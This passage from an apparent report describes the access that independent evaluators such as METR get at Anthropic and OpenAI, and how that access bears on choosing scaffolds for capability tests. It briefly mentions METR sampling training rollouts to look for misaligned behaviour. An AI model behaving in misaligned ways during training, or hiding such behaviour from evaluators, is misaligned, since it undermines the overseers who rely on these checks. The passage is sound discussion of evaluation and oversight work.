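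Anthropic's October 2026 arrangement with METR goes much further. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants the access to include training, and encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. Model architecture is an exception, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

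None of these accounts mentions call formats or training scaffolds, but METR's team should be able to ask the people who chose them. Other evaluators have less opportunity to ask. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three tiers of access, with METR alone at the top. At the lowest tier, organisations such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

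OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of resources for assessors, which includes model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms that let METR sample rollouts (trajectories from training) from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A few rollouts would probably show the call format, the tools, how earlier reasoning is treated and any budget signals, so sampling them gives the most direct access to the facts in the table.

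However, METR's task is to look for misaligned behaviour in that run, not to measure what the model can do. The other three assessments also concern alignment, safeguards or the model's internal workings. The published terms do not commit OpenAI to explaining how its training should affect the choice of scaffold in capability tests.

Critics say assessors are getting much less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look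 independent at all* (2026) contrasts the terms with METR's October proposal, which asked for access to infrastructure and code, including training code, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

These limits matter a great deal when an evaluator is looking for something a company wants to hide, but less when choosing a scaffold, because a few training rollouts and one conversation with an engineer could settle most of the six facts. Passing the answers on may be harder. Clubic reports that METR's team at Anthropic works in isolation, and that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see its work. What the team's six members learn about Claude's training may never reach the colleagues who set up scaffolds for METR's capability tests.
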